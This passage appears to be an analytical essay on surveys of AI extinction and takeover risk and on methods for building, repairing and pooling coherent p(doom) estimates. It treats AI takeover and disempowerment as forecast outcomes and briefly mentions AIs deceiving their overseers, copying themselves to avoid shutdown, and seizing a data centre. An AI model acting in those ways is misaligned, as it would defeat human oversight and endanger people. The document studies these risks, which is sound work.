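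The difference between the groups is smaller than it looks from the medians. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who got the loss-of-control question. That four-point difference took the share past one half, which doubled the median. With samples of 1,321 and 661, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, which makes chance a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out.

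Researchers probably became somewhat more worried between 2023 and 2024. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, but the typical researcher's estimate of the danger didn't necessarily double. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%, and the share giving at least 10% across all three versions of the question rose from about 47% to 51%.

### Why a more specific disaster can seem more likely

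People sometimes judge a detailed story more probable than one of the events in it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely during 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone.

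The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" may have made extinction easier for AI researchers to imagine in the same way, by giving them a cause. Someone who reads only that "AI advances" might cause extinction has to think of a way for it to happen, and may give up quickly and write 1%.

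A related effect appears when a question lists the parts of an event. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported asking Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who estimated the share from natural causes as a whole gave 58% on average. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Naming the parts reminded people of causes they would otherwise have overlooked or underrated.

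This could affect any forecast that adds up routes to disaster. Someone who separately estimates takeover, misuse, war and gradual disempowerment will probably reach a higher total than if she had estimated "an AI catastrophe" as a whole. The higher total isn't necessarily less accurate, since she may have forgotten a route when she estimated the whole. But in earlier evidence from chains of stages, people reached lower figures when they had to multiply the probabilities of several conditions that disaster requires. A forecaster's answer can therefore depend on whether she lists ways for disaster to happen or things that must go wrong first.

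Listing the alternatives to a disaster may also lower the probability people give it. All the researchers in the 2023 survey were asked to divide 100% among five long-run impacts of very advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad was 9%. When 1,321 of them were asked separately about extinction or severe disempowerment, the mean was 16.2%. Most people would call permanent disempowerment extremely bad, so we would expect the 9% to be the higher figure. People answering the five-part question were also told to assume that the advanced AI would exist, which should have raised their answers, if anything.

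One plausible explanation is that respondents gave the worst outcome less probability because they also had to assign probability to four others. Some may instead have thought that humanity could lose power without an extremely bad result. Here the same people answered both questions, and AI Impacts has published the anonymised data, so readers could count how many gave extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than an extremely bad outcome.

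The largest known effect of wording comes from FRI's tournament, which also surveyed college graduates who weren't experts. Grace and colleagues report that the graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The much lower estimates came from those who first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X".

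A researcher who writes 5% may therefore mean something like 0.001%. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely for the median answer. Someone who meant a tiny number and wanted to write a whole percentage would choose 0% or 1%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also give similar or slightly higher figures, even though they have had more time to compare the danger with other rare events. These are good reasons to doubt that most researchers who answered 5% meant a tiny number, but they don't show that 5% is accurate, or that researchers would stick to it if a survey gave them the odds of a lightning strike for comparison.

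### Disempowerment and lost value

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked about human extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question, to cover every outcome that would effectively end humanity. Newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but AI Impacts never asked how respondents divided their answers between the two outcomes. It says there is some evidence that extinction makes up a small share, because some respondents wrote in other risks and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

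A researcher who gives a 10% probability to "extinction or disempowerment" from AI could put the probability of extinction alone anywhere from 0% to 10%. If she puts it at 1%, she can correctly say that humanity has a 99% chance of avoiding extinction from AI, and a journalist can correctly report that she sees a 10% chance of the combined event.

The summit attendees' median for a similar event was much higher, at 25% by 2100, with individual estimates from 5% to 95%. Their comments show that they weren't all estimating the same thing. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but didn't think disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third excluded cases where humanity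 deliberately hands over to successors that share many of its values. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now.

On the second reading, biological humans could die out without the survey's event happening at all, provided that "extinction" doesn't cover their replacement by such successors. On a stricter reading, any future in which AIs make the important decisions forever counts, however well people live. Two attendees with identical expectations could therefore have given 10% and 60%. (Shlegeris's 35% for a takeover within ten years comes from a comment on this survey, and it leaves out every gradual loss of power.)

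Bensinger asked about the value of the future instead of using the word "disempowerment". He also asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety, and the median answer was 20%. By "drastically less" he meant a large relative loss, so losing one galaxy wouldn't count, but losing a tenth of all reachable galaxies would. One reader wasn't sure whether a future 99.9% as good as possible might qualify, since 0.1% of something astronomically large is still enormous. By Bensinger's definition, a future in which everyone survives and flourishes on nine tenths of the available resources is a disaster, so we can infer very little about survival from the 30% in his survey.

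In another survey from around the same time, 75 people in the same field estimated the probability of a wider range of catastrophes. The range covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including one caused by people misusing AI. The median estimate was only 10%, a third of Bensinger's figure for catastrophe caused by AI systems not doing what their deployers intended.

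The two surveys had partly different respondents. Among those who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. The median answer from MIRI staff was 70%. Without them and the people who named no employer, Bensinger's median was still 26%, so their answers account for only a little of the gap.

The answer format may also have affected the results. Bensinger let people write any probability, while the other survey offered a list of options that began at 0.0001%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger suggested that a list like this makes low answers seem normal. Some respondents to the other survey may also have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite the definition they were given. Extinction is a narrower event, so this reading would lower the median.

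### Smaller disasters and longer periods

FRI's tournament asked about two AI disasters that differed only in the number of deaths. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, a ratio of four. For superforecasters the ratio was about five. Both groups evidently expected most AI disasters on this scale to leave survivors, although ratios of medians are only rough evidence of this.

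Widening the definition from extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity didn't bring the two groups much closer. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and six times for the wider definition. In percentage points, the gap grew from under 3 to about 10. The groups must therefore disagree partly about whether AI will cause a huge disaster at all, not just about whether anyone would survive it.

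The gap almost disappeared in FRI's follow-up study, but the study changed both the range of harms and the time period. For eight weeks, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. By the end they could summarise one another's arguments well, but the sceptics still gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the worried group 20%. When FRI asked about a much broader set of harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%.

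The longer period probably accounts for much of this. Both groups gave about a 90% chance to AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The worried group also placed most of its probability of disaster before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly across the thousand years. The broader definition must have contributed too, since it included a world of very unhappy people, which isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about existential catastrophe over a thousand years, or about broad harms by 2100, so we can't separate the two effects.

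A sceptic in this study could truthfully claim a 99.88% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI this century, yet the same person gives a nearly one in three chance that AI will eventually kill much of humanity or make life miserable. Someone who heard only the first figure might reasonably think the sceptic was confident that AI will go well.

The sceptics doubted theoretical arguments with many steps but said they would take more notice if AI systems showed dangerous abilities or sought power in the real world. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, FRI expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

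Several forecasts from FRI's 2026 panel assume a particular speed of AI progress. If AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance that it will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median is 10%. For the same disaster by 2030, the medians are 0.08% in the slower scenario and 1% in the faster one.

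Someone who quotes only the 10% leaves out how likely rapid progress is. *Introducing LEAP*, which describes an earlier wave of the same panel, gives the average expert's probability as 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. This leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk by 2100 in that middle case is somewhere from 2% to 10%, the overall risk is between

0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 2% = 3.8%

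and

0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 10% = 7.8%

The calculation is only a rough guide, because the formula holds for one person's probabilities and these figures are group medians and averages. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* also objected that FRI may have seriously misreported the answers about the speed of progress. Still, the calculation shows why the 10% shouldn't be compared directly with the 12% that AI experts gave in the tournament, which didn't assume rapid progress.

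The panel also considered disasters from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance that by 2100 some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. By that reasoning, "caused by AI" is a much looser condition than it first appears. If a government uses AI to plan a nuclear war, for example, one forecaster may attribute the deaths to AI and another may not.

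To forecast democratic decline, the panel estimated how many of today's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which rates how democratic countries are, currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040, but gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them if AI progresses rapidly, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Forecasters who expected more decline argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

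These forecasts don't measure permanent disempowerment, since these countries could become democracies again. But they cover a kind of harm that extinction surveys leave out, because a government can take away its citizens' power without killing many of them.

The MIT panel's definition of catastrophe was broad enough to include some damage to democracy, which helps explain why so many of its risks passed 10%. Even with affordable countermeasures, the experts put five of the 24 risks above 10%, including the centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Few people would call all of these doom. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts disagreed widely about which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%.

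Existential risk can almost disappear from survey answers when the question is about concern instead of probability. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher might think that AI has a 10% chance of permanently disempowering humanity and a 95% chance of flooding the internet with lies, but name the second as their main concern because it is already happening.

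Researchers who expect AI to go well may still see a real chance of disaster. Of the researchers surveyed in 2023, 68% thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Counting only how many researchers expected AI to be good or bad would have missed this.

### Who answers, and what they leave out

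People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. In 2023 AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers to take part in a survey, and 15% did. Of these, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is about 9% of everyone invited. For half of all the invited researchers to hold that view, about 49% of those who didn't reply would have to hold it too. If the share among those who didn't reply were 10 percentage points lower than among those who did, fewer than half of the invited researchers would hold it.

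There is decent evidence that researchers who didn't answer the AI Impacts survey aren't much less worried than those who did. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning extinction, and AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part, which should have attracted some who had no strong views. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because of the extinction questions. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, which makes it unlikely that activists produced the result.

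AI Impacts also compared the people who replied with those who didn't. Women were about two thirds as likely to reply as the average, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. These differences partly offset each other. The comparison can't show whether people who replied held different opinions from people of the same sex and background who didn't.

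The 2024 survey had a lower response rate, 10%. It also probably underrepresents the people who know the newest systems best, because AI Impacts finds researchers through papers at certain conferences, where the leading AI companies now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face.

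Selection is a much bigger problem for the summit survey. Its organisers invited people because they were leaders in reducing existential risk, and few people do that work if they think the risk is negligible. The published figures also include only attendees who agreed to share their answers. One critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field, and complained that some had been encouraged to read essays by the field's most prominent members before the survey asked for their priorities. The 25% figure is useful for learning what this community believes, but it would make no sense to average it with the AI researchers' 10%.

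Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He thought many took the perspective of "AI-doomers", and he disliked being told to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. The second objection is a fair criticism of the five-part question about long-run impacts, but it doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, which don't make that assumption and got similar medians.

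Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The experiments on wording suggest that specifying a mechanism would introduce its own bias, since a vivid mechanism can make an event seem more likely. To avoid relying on either version, a survey could ask some people a general question and give others a list of mechanisms, as AI Impacts partly does, and then ask everyone to answer both versions at the end.

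Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts didn't invite people from the main conferences on AI ethics. Including them could raise or lower the survey's estimates. They might think extinction is less likely and that governments and companies are more likely to use AI to oppress people, but oppression would count as a catastrophe only if it was permanent and severe. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about existential risk from AI. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that she had written one of the best collections of arguments against expecting AI to kill everyone.

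Dietterich's strongest complaint is that most respondents probably don't analyze the question carefully before they write down a number. Grace and colleagues largely agree. They warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that the answers vary too much for most of them to be close to the truth. The surveys are much better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen, but they do show that serious concern about the danger isn't limited to a few eccentrics.

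Adding respondents to a survey doesn't help if they all learned their answers from the same source. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' general question to 241 AI models in November. The median answer was 10%, and nine tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle nine tenths of human researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' answers varied far less, but 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what humans have written.

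Kauk's prompt went on to describe four possible causes of the disaster, with examples such as engineered pathogens and AIs that deceive their overseers. The researchers hadn't seen these descriptions, but the models processed the whole prompt before answering. If such lists affect models as they did the Stanford students, some of that 10% may come from the prompt.

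## Building a consistent set of estimates from a 99% chance of no extinction

Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of avoiding extinction from AI still has to divide those 99 percentage points among very different futures. They can do this by answering a few more questions, and can then calculate most versions of p(doom) from the results.

### The procedure

1. Choose a deadline and decide which causes count.
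2. List the possible outcomes as a partition, with no gaps or overlaps.
3. Turn the list into questions, each of which assumes particular answers to the earlier ones.
4. Give a probability for each answer.
5. Multiply along each route, and check that the outcomes sum to 100%.
6. Compare the results with direct guesses written down before doing the arithmetic.

Take three invented people, Anna, Ben and Clara, who each give a 99% chance that AI won't cause human extinction. They agree to count an event if it has become irreversible by 2100, even if the last person dies later. They consider only outcomes that AI causes, which leaves a gap, because a century that ends with an asteroid killing everyone doesn't belong anywhere on a list of AI outcomes. They close the gap by assuming that nothing else wipes out humanity. They then write five outcomes:

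- **Extinction:** AI causes the death of every human.
- **Survived takeover:** AI systems permanently seize power, and people survive.
- **Human dictatorship:** One person or a small group uses AI to rule the world permanently.
- **Most value lost:** None of these happens by 2100, but the future ends up less than half as good as it could have been.
- **Going well:** None of the first three happens by 2100, and the future ends up at least half as good as it could have been.

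A takeover can cause extinction, so each future counts only under the first description that fits it. The last two outcomes can't have a 2100 deadline, because a world that is free in 2100 could still end in either one. They depend instead on how the future eventually turns out. A takeover in 2150 would therefore usually count as "most value lost", so that outcome covers much more than subtle moral mistakes.

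Without a rule like this, a list of disasters usually isn't a partition. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki use three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) and warn that they can overlap and that the chances of avoiding each one shouldn't be multiplied. If someone gives a 90% chance of avoiding each endpoint, multiplying gives a 73% chance of avoiding all three, but the real figure could be anywhere from 70%, if no two can happen together, to 90%, if they always happen together.

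### Three ways to divide the 99%

Anna, Ben and Clara all assume, for simplicity, that AI can't cause extinction without first taking over. They answer four questions.

| Question | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI permanently take over? | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| If it does, will everyone die? | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| If it doesn't, will a person or small group use AI to rule permanently? | 1% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
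| If nobody has seized permanent power, will the future go well? | 97% | 70% | 17.4% |

(A real person would say 10% instead of 10.4%. The extra digit only keeps the totals round.) Ben's answers multiply as follows:

Extinction: 4% × 25% = 1%

Survived takeover: 4% × 75% = 3%

Human dictatorship: 96% × 10.4% = 10%

Most value lost: 96% × 89.6% × 30% = 26%

Going well: 96% × 89.6% × 70% = 60%

The same arithmetic gives the other two columns.

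| Outcome | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Survived takeover | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Human dictatorship | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Most value lost | 3% | 26% | 71% |
| Going well | 94% | 60% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three people have coherent estimates. Ben and Clara disagree only on the last question, where Clara thinks even free people would usually waste most of what they could achieve. Learning more about how AI systems behave might never resolve this disagreement, because they could agree completely about AI and still disagree about what makes a future good.

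Suppose Ben had directly guessed an 80% chance of "going well". His answers imply 60%, so he has to change something. If he keeps his first three answers, he would have to raise his last one to 93% to reach 80%. If 93% seems far too high, his direct guess was probably too optimistic. If it seems reasonable, he may have answered the last question carelessly. He shouldn't automatically trust the calculated 60%, since the way he split up the question could have biased his answers.

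### Five versions of p(doom)

Some definitions of p(doom) need only addition. For others, the partition doesn't contain enough information. If someone asks for the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, Anna, Ben and Clara need to say how likely this is within each outcome. Suppose they all give 100% for extinction, 50% for a survived takeover, 20% for a dictatorship, 5% for a future that loses most of its value, and 2% for one that goes well. Ben's total is then

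1% + 3% × 0.5 + 10% × 0.2 + 26% × 0.05 + 60% × 0.02 = 7%

| What "doom" means | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI takes over, whether or not people survive | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 3.7% | 7% | 8.4% |
| Everyone dies, or nearly everyone permanently loses power | 3% | 14% | 14% |
| Humanity loses most of what it could have had | 6% | 40% | 85% |

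The last row assumes that neither AI rulers nor a dictator would build a good future. If Ben thought a fifth of dictators would eventually build one, his 40% would fall to 38%.

Anna expects the future to go well and Clara doesn't, but Anna would sound more worried if she reported a 6% chance of catastrophe under the broadest definition and Clara reported 4%, counting only takeover. Asking both for their chance of extinction wouldn't reveal the difference either, because they would give the same number.

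Two people can also reach similar totals by expecting very different things from AI. Growiec and Prettner calculate p(doom) from four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that AI able to do every job better than people arrives. Then p₂ is the chance that it takes over the most important decisions, p₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned, and p₄ is the chance that it starts with good goals but can't correct them when circumstances change. Each assumes the earlier steps, so

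p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives a p(doom) of 19%, which they compare with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20%. To match Elon Musk's 10–20%, they assume that the AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and has a 10% chance of failing in each of the last two ways, which gives 15%. They stress that these inputs are their own illustrations and shouldn't be attributed to Bengio or Musk. The chance that AI takes control and runs the world well is 65% in the version with a 15% p(doom), but only 6% in the version with 19%.

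Growiec and Prettner use "takeover" for any transfer of the main decisions to AI, even one that people choose and benefit from, so their 80% can't be compared with Ben's 4%. They also say that p(doom) typically refers to extinction this century, but their formula covers extinction or permanent disempowerment. To get a probability of extinction from it, we would also need to estimate how likely doom is to mean extinction rather than permanent disempowerment.

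### From extinction to takeover

Many people have an opinion about extinction but have never estimated the chance of an AI takeover. The first may already determine the second. Write E for extinction from AI and T for a takeover. Extinction happens either through a takeover or without one, so

P(E) = P(T) × P(E given T) + P(E without T)

Rearranging gives

P(T) = [P(E) − P(E without T)] / P(E given T)

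If all extinction comes through takeover, there is nothing to subtract. The chance of takeover implied by a 1% chance of extinction then depends heavily on how likely a takeover would be to cause extinction.

| Chance that a takeover kills everyone | Implied chance of takeover | Implied chance of a survived takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 4% | 3% |
| 5% | 20% | 19% |

The 90% is the minimum that MIRI's forecast implies, the 25% is Greenblatt's 2025 estimate, and the 5% is invented. If someone holds her chance of extinction at 1%, believing that takeovers are unlikely to kill people commits her to a higher chance of takeover, even though she may think this belief makes her more optimistic.

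The implied chance of takeover is lower if AI could also cause extinction in other ways. Suppose 0.4 percentage points of the 1% come from people using obedient AI to design a virus, leaving 0.6% for takeover. If a takeover kills everyone 25% of the time, the implied chance of takeover is 0.6% / 0.25, or 2.4%.

The probability of extinction given a takeover also depends on the deadline. Greenblatt counts deaths up to 300 years after a takeover, which fits Anna, Ben and Clara's rule about irreversible outcomes reasonably well. Someone who counts only deaths by 2100 needs a lower probability. If half of the extinctions caused by takeovers would be complete only after 2100, the 25% becomes 12.5%, and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 implies an 8% chance of takeover.

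The formula can also expose a conflict. Suppose someone says there is a 99.9% chance of avoiding extinction from AI and a 5% chance of an AI takeover. The chance that a takeover kills everyone can then be at most

0.1% / 5% = 2%

She may be happy with that. But if she agrees with Greenblatt's 25%, she has to raise her chance of extinction to at least 1.25%, lower her chance of takeover to at most 0.4%, or change both by smaller amounts.

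These calculations show which takeover estimate is consistent with beliefs someone already holds, but they aren't evidence about AI. Small errors in the starting beliefs can have large effects. If the chance of extinction given takeover is 5%, changing the overall chance of extinction from 1% to 2% moves the implied chance of takeover from 20% to 40%.

### Sorting the same futures by catastrophe

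The split between disempowerment with and without a catastrophe also works for all three of Sienicki and Sienicki's endpoints together. Write C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, X for any of the endpoints, and Q for the chance of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens. Then

P(X) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(X without C)

Ben can use this to check his earlier answers. He gives a 7% chance to C, the event that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Of those 7 points, extinction accounts for 1, takeover that humanity survives for 1.5, and dictatorship for 2, for a total of 4.5. His Q is therefore 1 − 4.5/7, or about 36%. The chance of extinction, takeover or dictatorship without mass death is 9.5%, with 1.5 points from takeover and 8 from dictatorship. Adding 4.5 and 9.5 gives 14%, the same total as before.

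About two thirds of Ben's 14% would therefore come from outcomes in which no catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. Anna's share is lower, at 43%, because she expects few dictatorships.

Sienicki and Sienicki's endpoints leave out a free and prosperous civilisation that mistreats its digital beings forever, because it hasn't died out, collapsed or lost its influence. Ben's partition would count it as "most value lost". An irreversible collapse would count under both, so if Ben gave part of his 26% to collapse, he would have to add that part to the 14%.

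### Repairing estimates that conflict

Suppose a fourth person holds the estimates from the betting example. She gives a 10% chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity because people can't control it, but only a 5% chance that it does so for any reason. To be consistent, she has to change at least one number.

Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, discusses a natural approach, which is to move to the coherent credences that require the least change. One common measure squares each change and adds up the results. The nearest coherent pair must give both events the same probability, x, because if the wider event were strictly more probable, the two numbers could move closer to the originals without breaking the rule. The total squared change is

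(10 − x)² + (x − 5)²

and this is smallest at x = 7.5. The repaired estimates are therefore 7.5% for both events.

Replacing an incoherent forecast with the nearest coherent one improves its score whatever happens, according to a theorem by Predd and colleagues that Hess and Levine (2024) state in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*. The theorem applies to any scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs, as long as the measure of distance matches the rule. The table uses squared errors, so lower numbers are better.

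| What happens | Penalty for 10% and 5% | Penalty for 7.5% and 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 0.0125 | 0.0113 |
| The wider event only | 0.9125 | 0.8613 |
| Both events | 1.7125 | 1.7113 |

The gain is tiny unless the wider event happens without the narrower one. The theorem also doesn't show whether 7.5% is a good estimate, because it compares the repaired pair only with the original. Another coherent pair might score much better than either.

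The result also depends on how we measure distance. With a measure based on the logarithmic score, both estimates in the nearest pair are about 7.1%. The choice of measure matters more in one of Pettigrew's examples, where a flu expert gives 50% to a pandemic in a particular year and 10% to no pandemic. The squared measure requires adding the same amount to each, which produces 70% and 30%. A logarithmic measure requires multiplying both by the same number, which produces 83% and 17%.

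Lists that contain small probabilities need to be corrected carefully. Suppose Ben had accidentally given 36% to "most value lost", so that his five outcomes summed to 110%. Subtracting two points from each would make his chance of extinction −1%. The nearest coherent list by squared distance sets extinction to zero and takes 2.25 points from each of the others, so a mistake about moral progress would lead him to rule out extinction entirely. Dividing every figure by 1.1 is much more sensible, since it leaves extinction at 0.9%, but finding the original mistake would be better still.

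The same is true of the 10% and the 5%. Replacing both with 7.5% assigns no probability to AI destroying or disempowering humanity for reasons other than loss of control. The person who gave the original numbers probably doesn't believe that, since people could also use obedient AI to do it deliberately. We should ask her how likely those other reasons are. If she says 3% and still believes her 10%, the wider event has a probability of 13%. If she trusts her 5% more, the narrower event has a probability of 2%. Either pair reflects her opinion better than the average does.

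### Averaging several people's estimates

If Anna, Ben and Clara want to publish a joint forecast, the simplest method is to average their probabilities for each outcome. Because each person's list sums to 100%, the averages do too.

Some forecasters prefer to average log-odds. An event with a 20% probability has odds of 1 to 4, and its log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Averaging log-odds gives more weight to very high and very low probabilities. But averaging them separately for each outcome can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%.

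| Outcome | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 1% |
| Survived takeover | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Human dictatorship | 7% | 4.8% |
| Most value lost | 33.3% | 23% |
| Going well | 56.3% | 61.6% |
| Total | 100% | 92.5% |

The second column leaves 7.5% unassigned to any outcome. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same objection with an example of three experts and three outcomes. If each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two, averaging their log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, and the total is 97.4%.

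Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of people's probabilities for each outcome, then scales the results up until they sum to 100%. Anna, Ben and Clara's geometric means sum to 69.3%, mainly because the three disagree so much about the last two outcomes. Scaling these up raises the probability of every outcome, so extinction becomes 1.4% even though all three gave it 1%. If they had pooled only "extinction" and "no extinction", extinction would have stayed at 1%. The pooled chance of extinction therefore depends on how finely they divide the futures in which people survive.

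Supporters of logarithmic pooling can point to other advantages. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says that it typically does better than averaging probabilities on real forecasts, and suggests that this may be because experts who call something very unlikely have more influence on the result. Logarithmic pooling also gives the same result whether people respond to new evidence before or after pooling, which ordinary averaging usually doesn't. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can have this property and also preserve sums when outcomes are combined. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* argues that the inconsistency comes from merging outcomes and isn't a fault in the pooling. Some statisticians add that we shouldn't expect a group's forecast to behave like one person's beliefs.

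For a single yes-or-no question, accuracy may be a good reason to prefer averaging log-odds. But a joint forecast of extinction, takeover and lost value needs to show how its probabilities fit together, and this is easier to see when the probabilities themselves are averaged. Averaging probabilities also keeps extinction at 1% when everyone gives it 1%, rather than raising it to 1.4%.

Even with ordinary averages, people should average their probabilities of the final outcomes, not their answers to the conditional questions. The three people's average chance of takeover is 3.33%, and their average chance that a takeover kills everyone is 33.3%. Multiplying these gives a 1.1% chance of extinction, which none of them believes.

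Researchers can also repair and combine a panel's forecasts in one step. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes a method by Osherson and Vardi that finds the coherent forecasts with the smallest total squared difference from the panel's. This is useful when each expert has answered different questions. But if experts understood "takeover" differently, the method would treat the misunderstanding as noise and produce a compromise between forecasts of different events.

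### Consistency over time

If a person expects to respond sensibly to evidence, her estimate today should also equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one, because otherwise she already has a reason to change her estimate.

Suppose Anna gives extinction 1% today. If there were a 20% chance that she would later give it 10%, those futures alone would contribute

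20% × 10% = 2%

to the average, which is already more than 1%. She should therefore give at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%, and she can go that high only if she expects to fall to zero in every other case. In general, nobody should give more than a one in k chance that a credence will become k times as large. The rule applies to optimism as well. Anna gives 94% to "going well", so she should give at most a 12% chance of later thinking that the odds of a good future are even or worse.

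Anna's expectations about particular events can conflict with her 1% estimate of the chance of extinction. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system will seize control of a large data centre within five years, and that she would raise her estimate to 20% if it did. Her estimate today should then be at least 6% (30% × 20%). To resolve the conflict, she can raise her 1% estimate, decide that the seizure is less likely, or decide that it would raise her estimate by less.

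Expecting to become more worried can be consistent. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2050, and that extinction has a 1.25% chance if it does and no chance if it doesn't. Her overall estimate of extinction is 1%, but there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 1.25% when superintelligence arrives. The 20% chance that it will fall to zero balances this small, likely increase. But she would be inconsistent if she thought her estimate would probably rise to 10%.

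People don't follow the rule perfectly, but one large change doesn't prove that someone has broken it. Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate of about 5% within roughly a year. At 5%, he should have put the chance of it ever doubling at 50% at most, so the change need not have been surprising. Someone who discovers a mistake in her reasoning should correct it immediately, even if such a large change was very unlikely under her old estimate, because moving slowly to appear consistent would preserve the mistake.

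### What surviving the first years would show

Suppose advanced AI arrives and ten years pass without extinction, a takeover or a dictatorship. Ben should become more optimistic, but how much depends on how soon he expected each danger to appear. Say he expected those ten years to contain nine tenths of the risk of extinction and of a takeover that humanity survives, half of the risk of dictatorship, and a tenth of the risk of losing most value. He removes the futures that are now ruled out, which leaves 88.8 percentage points, and scales the remaining probabilities up to total 100%.

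| Outcome | Before | After ten good years |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 0.1% |
| Survived takeover | 3% | 0.3% |
| Human dictatorship | 10% | 5.6% |
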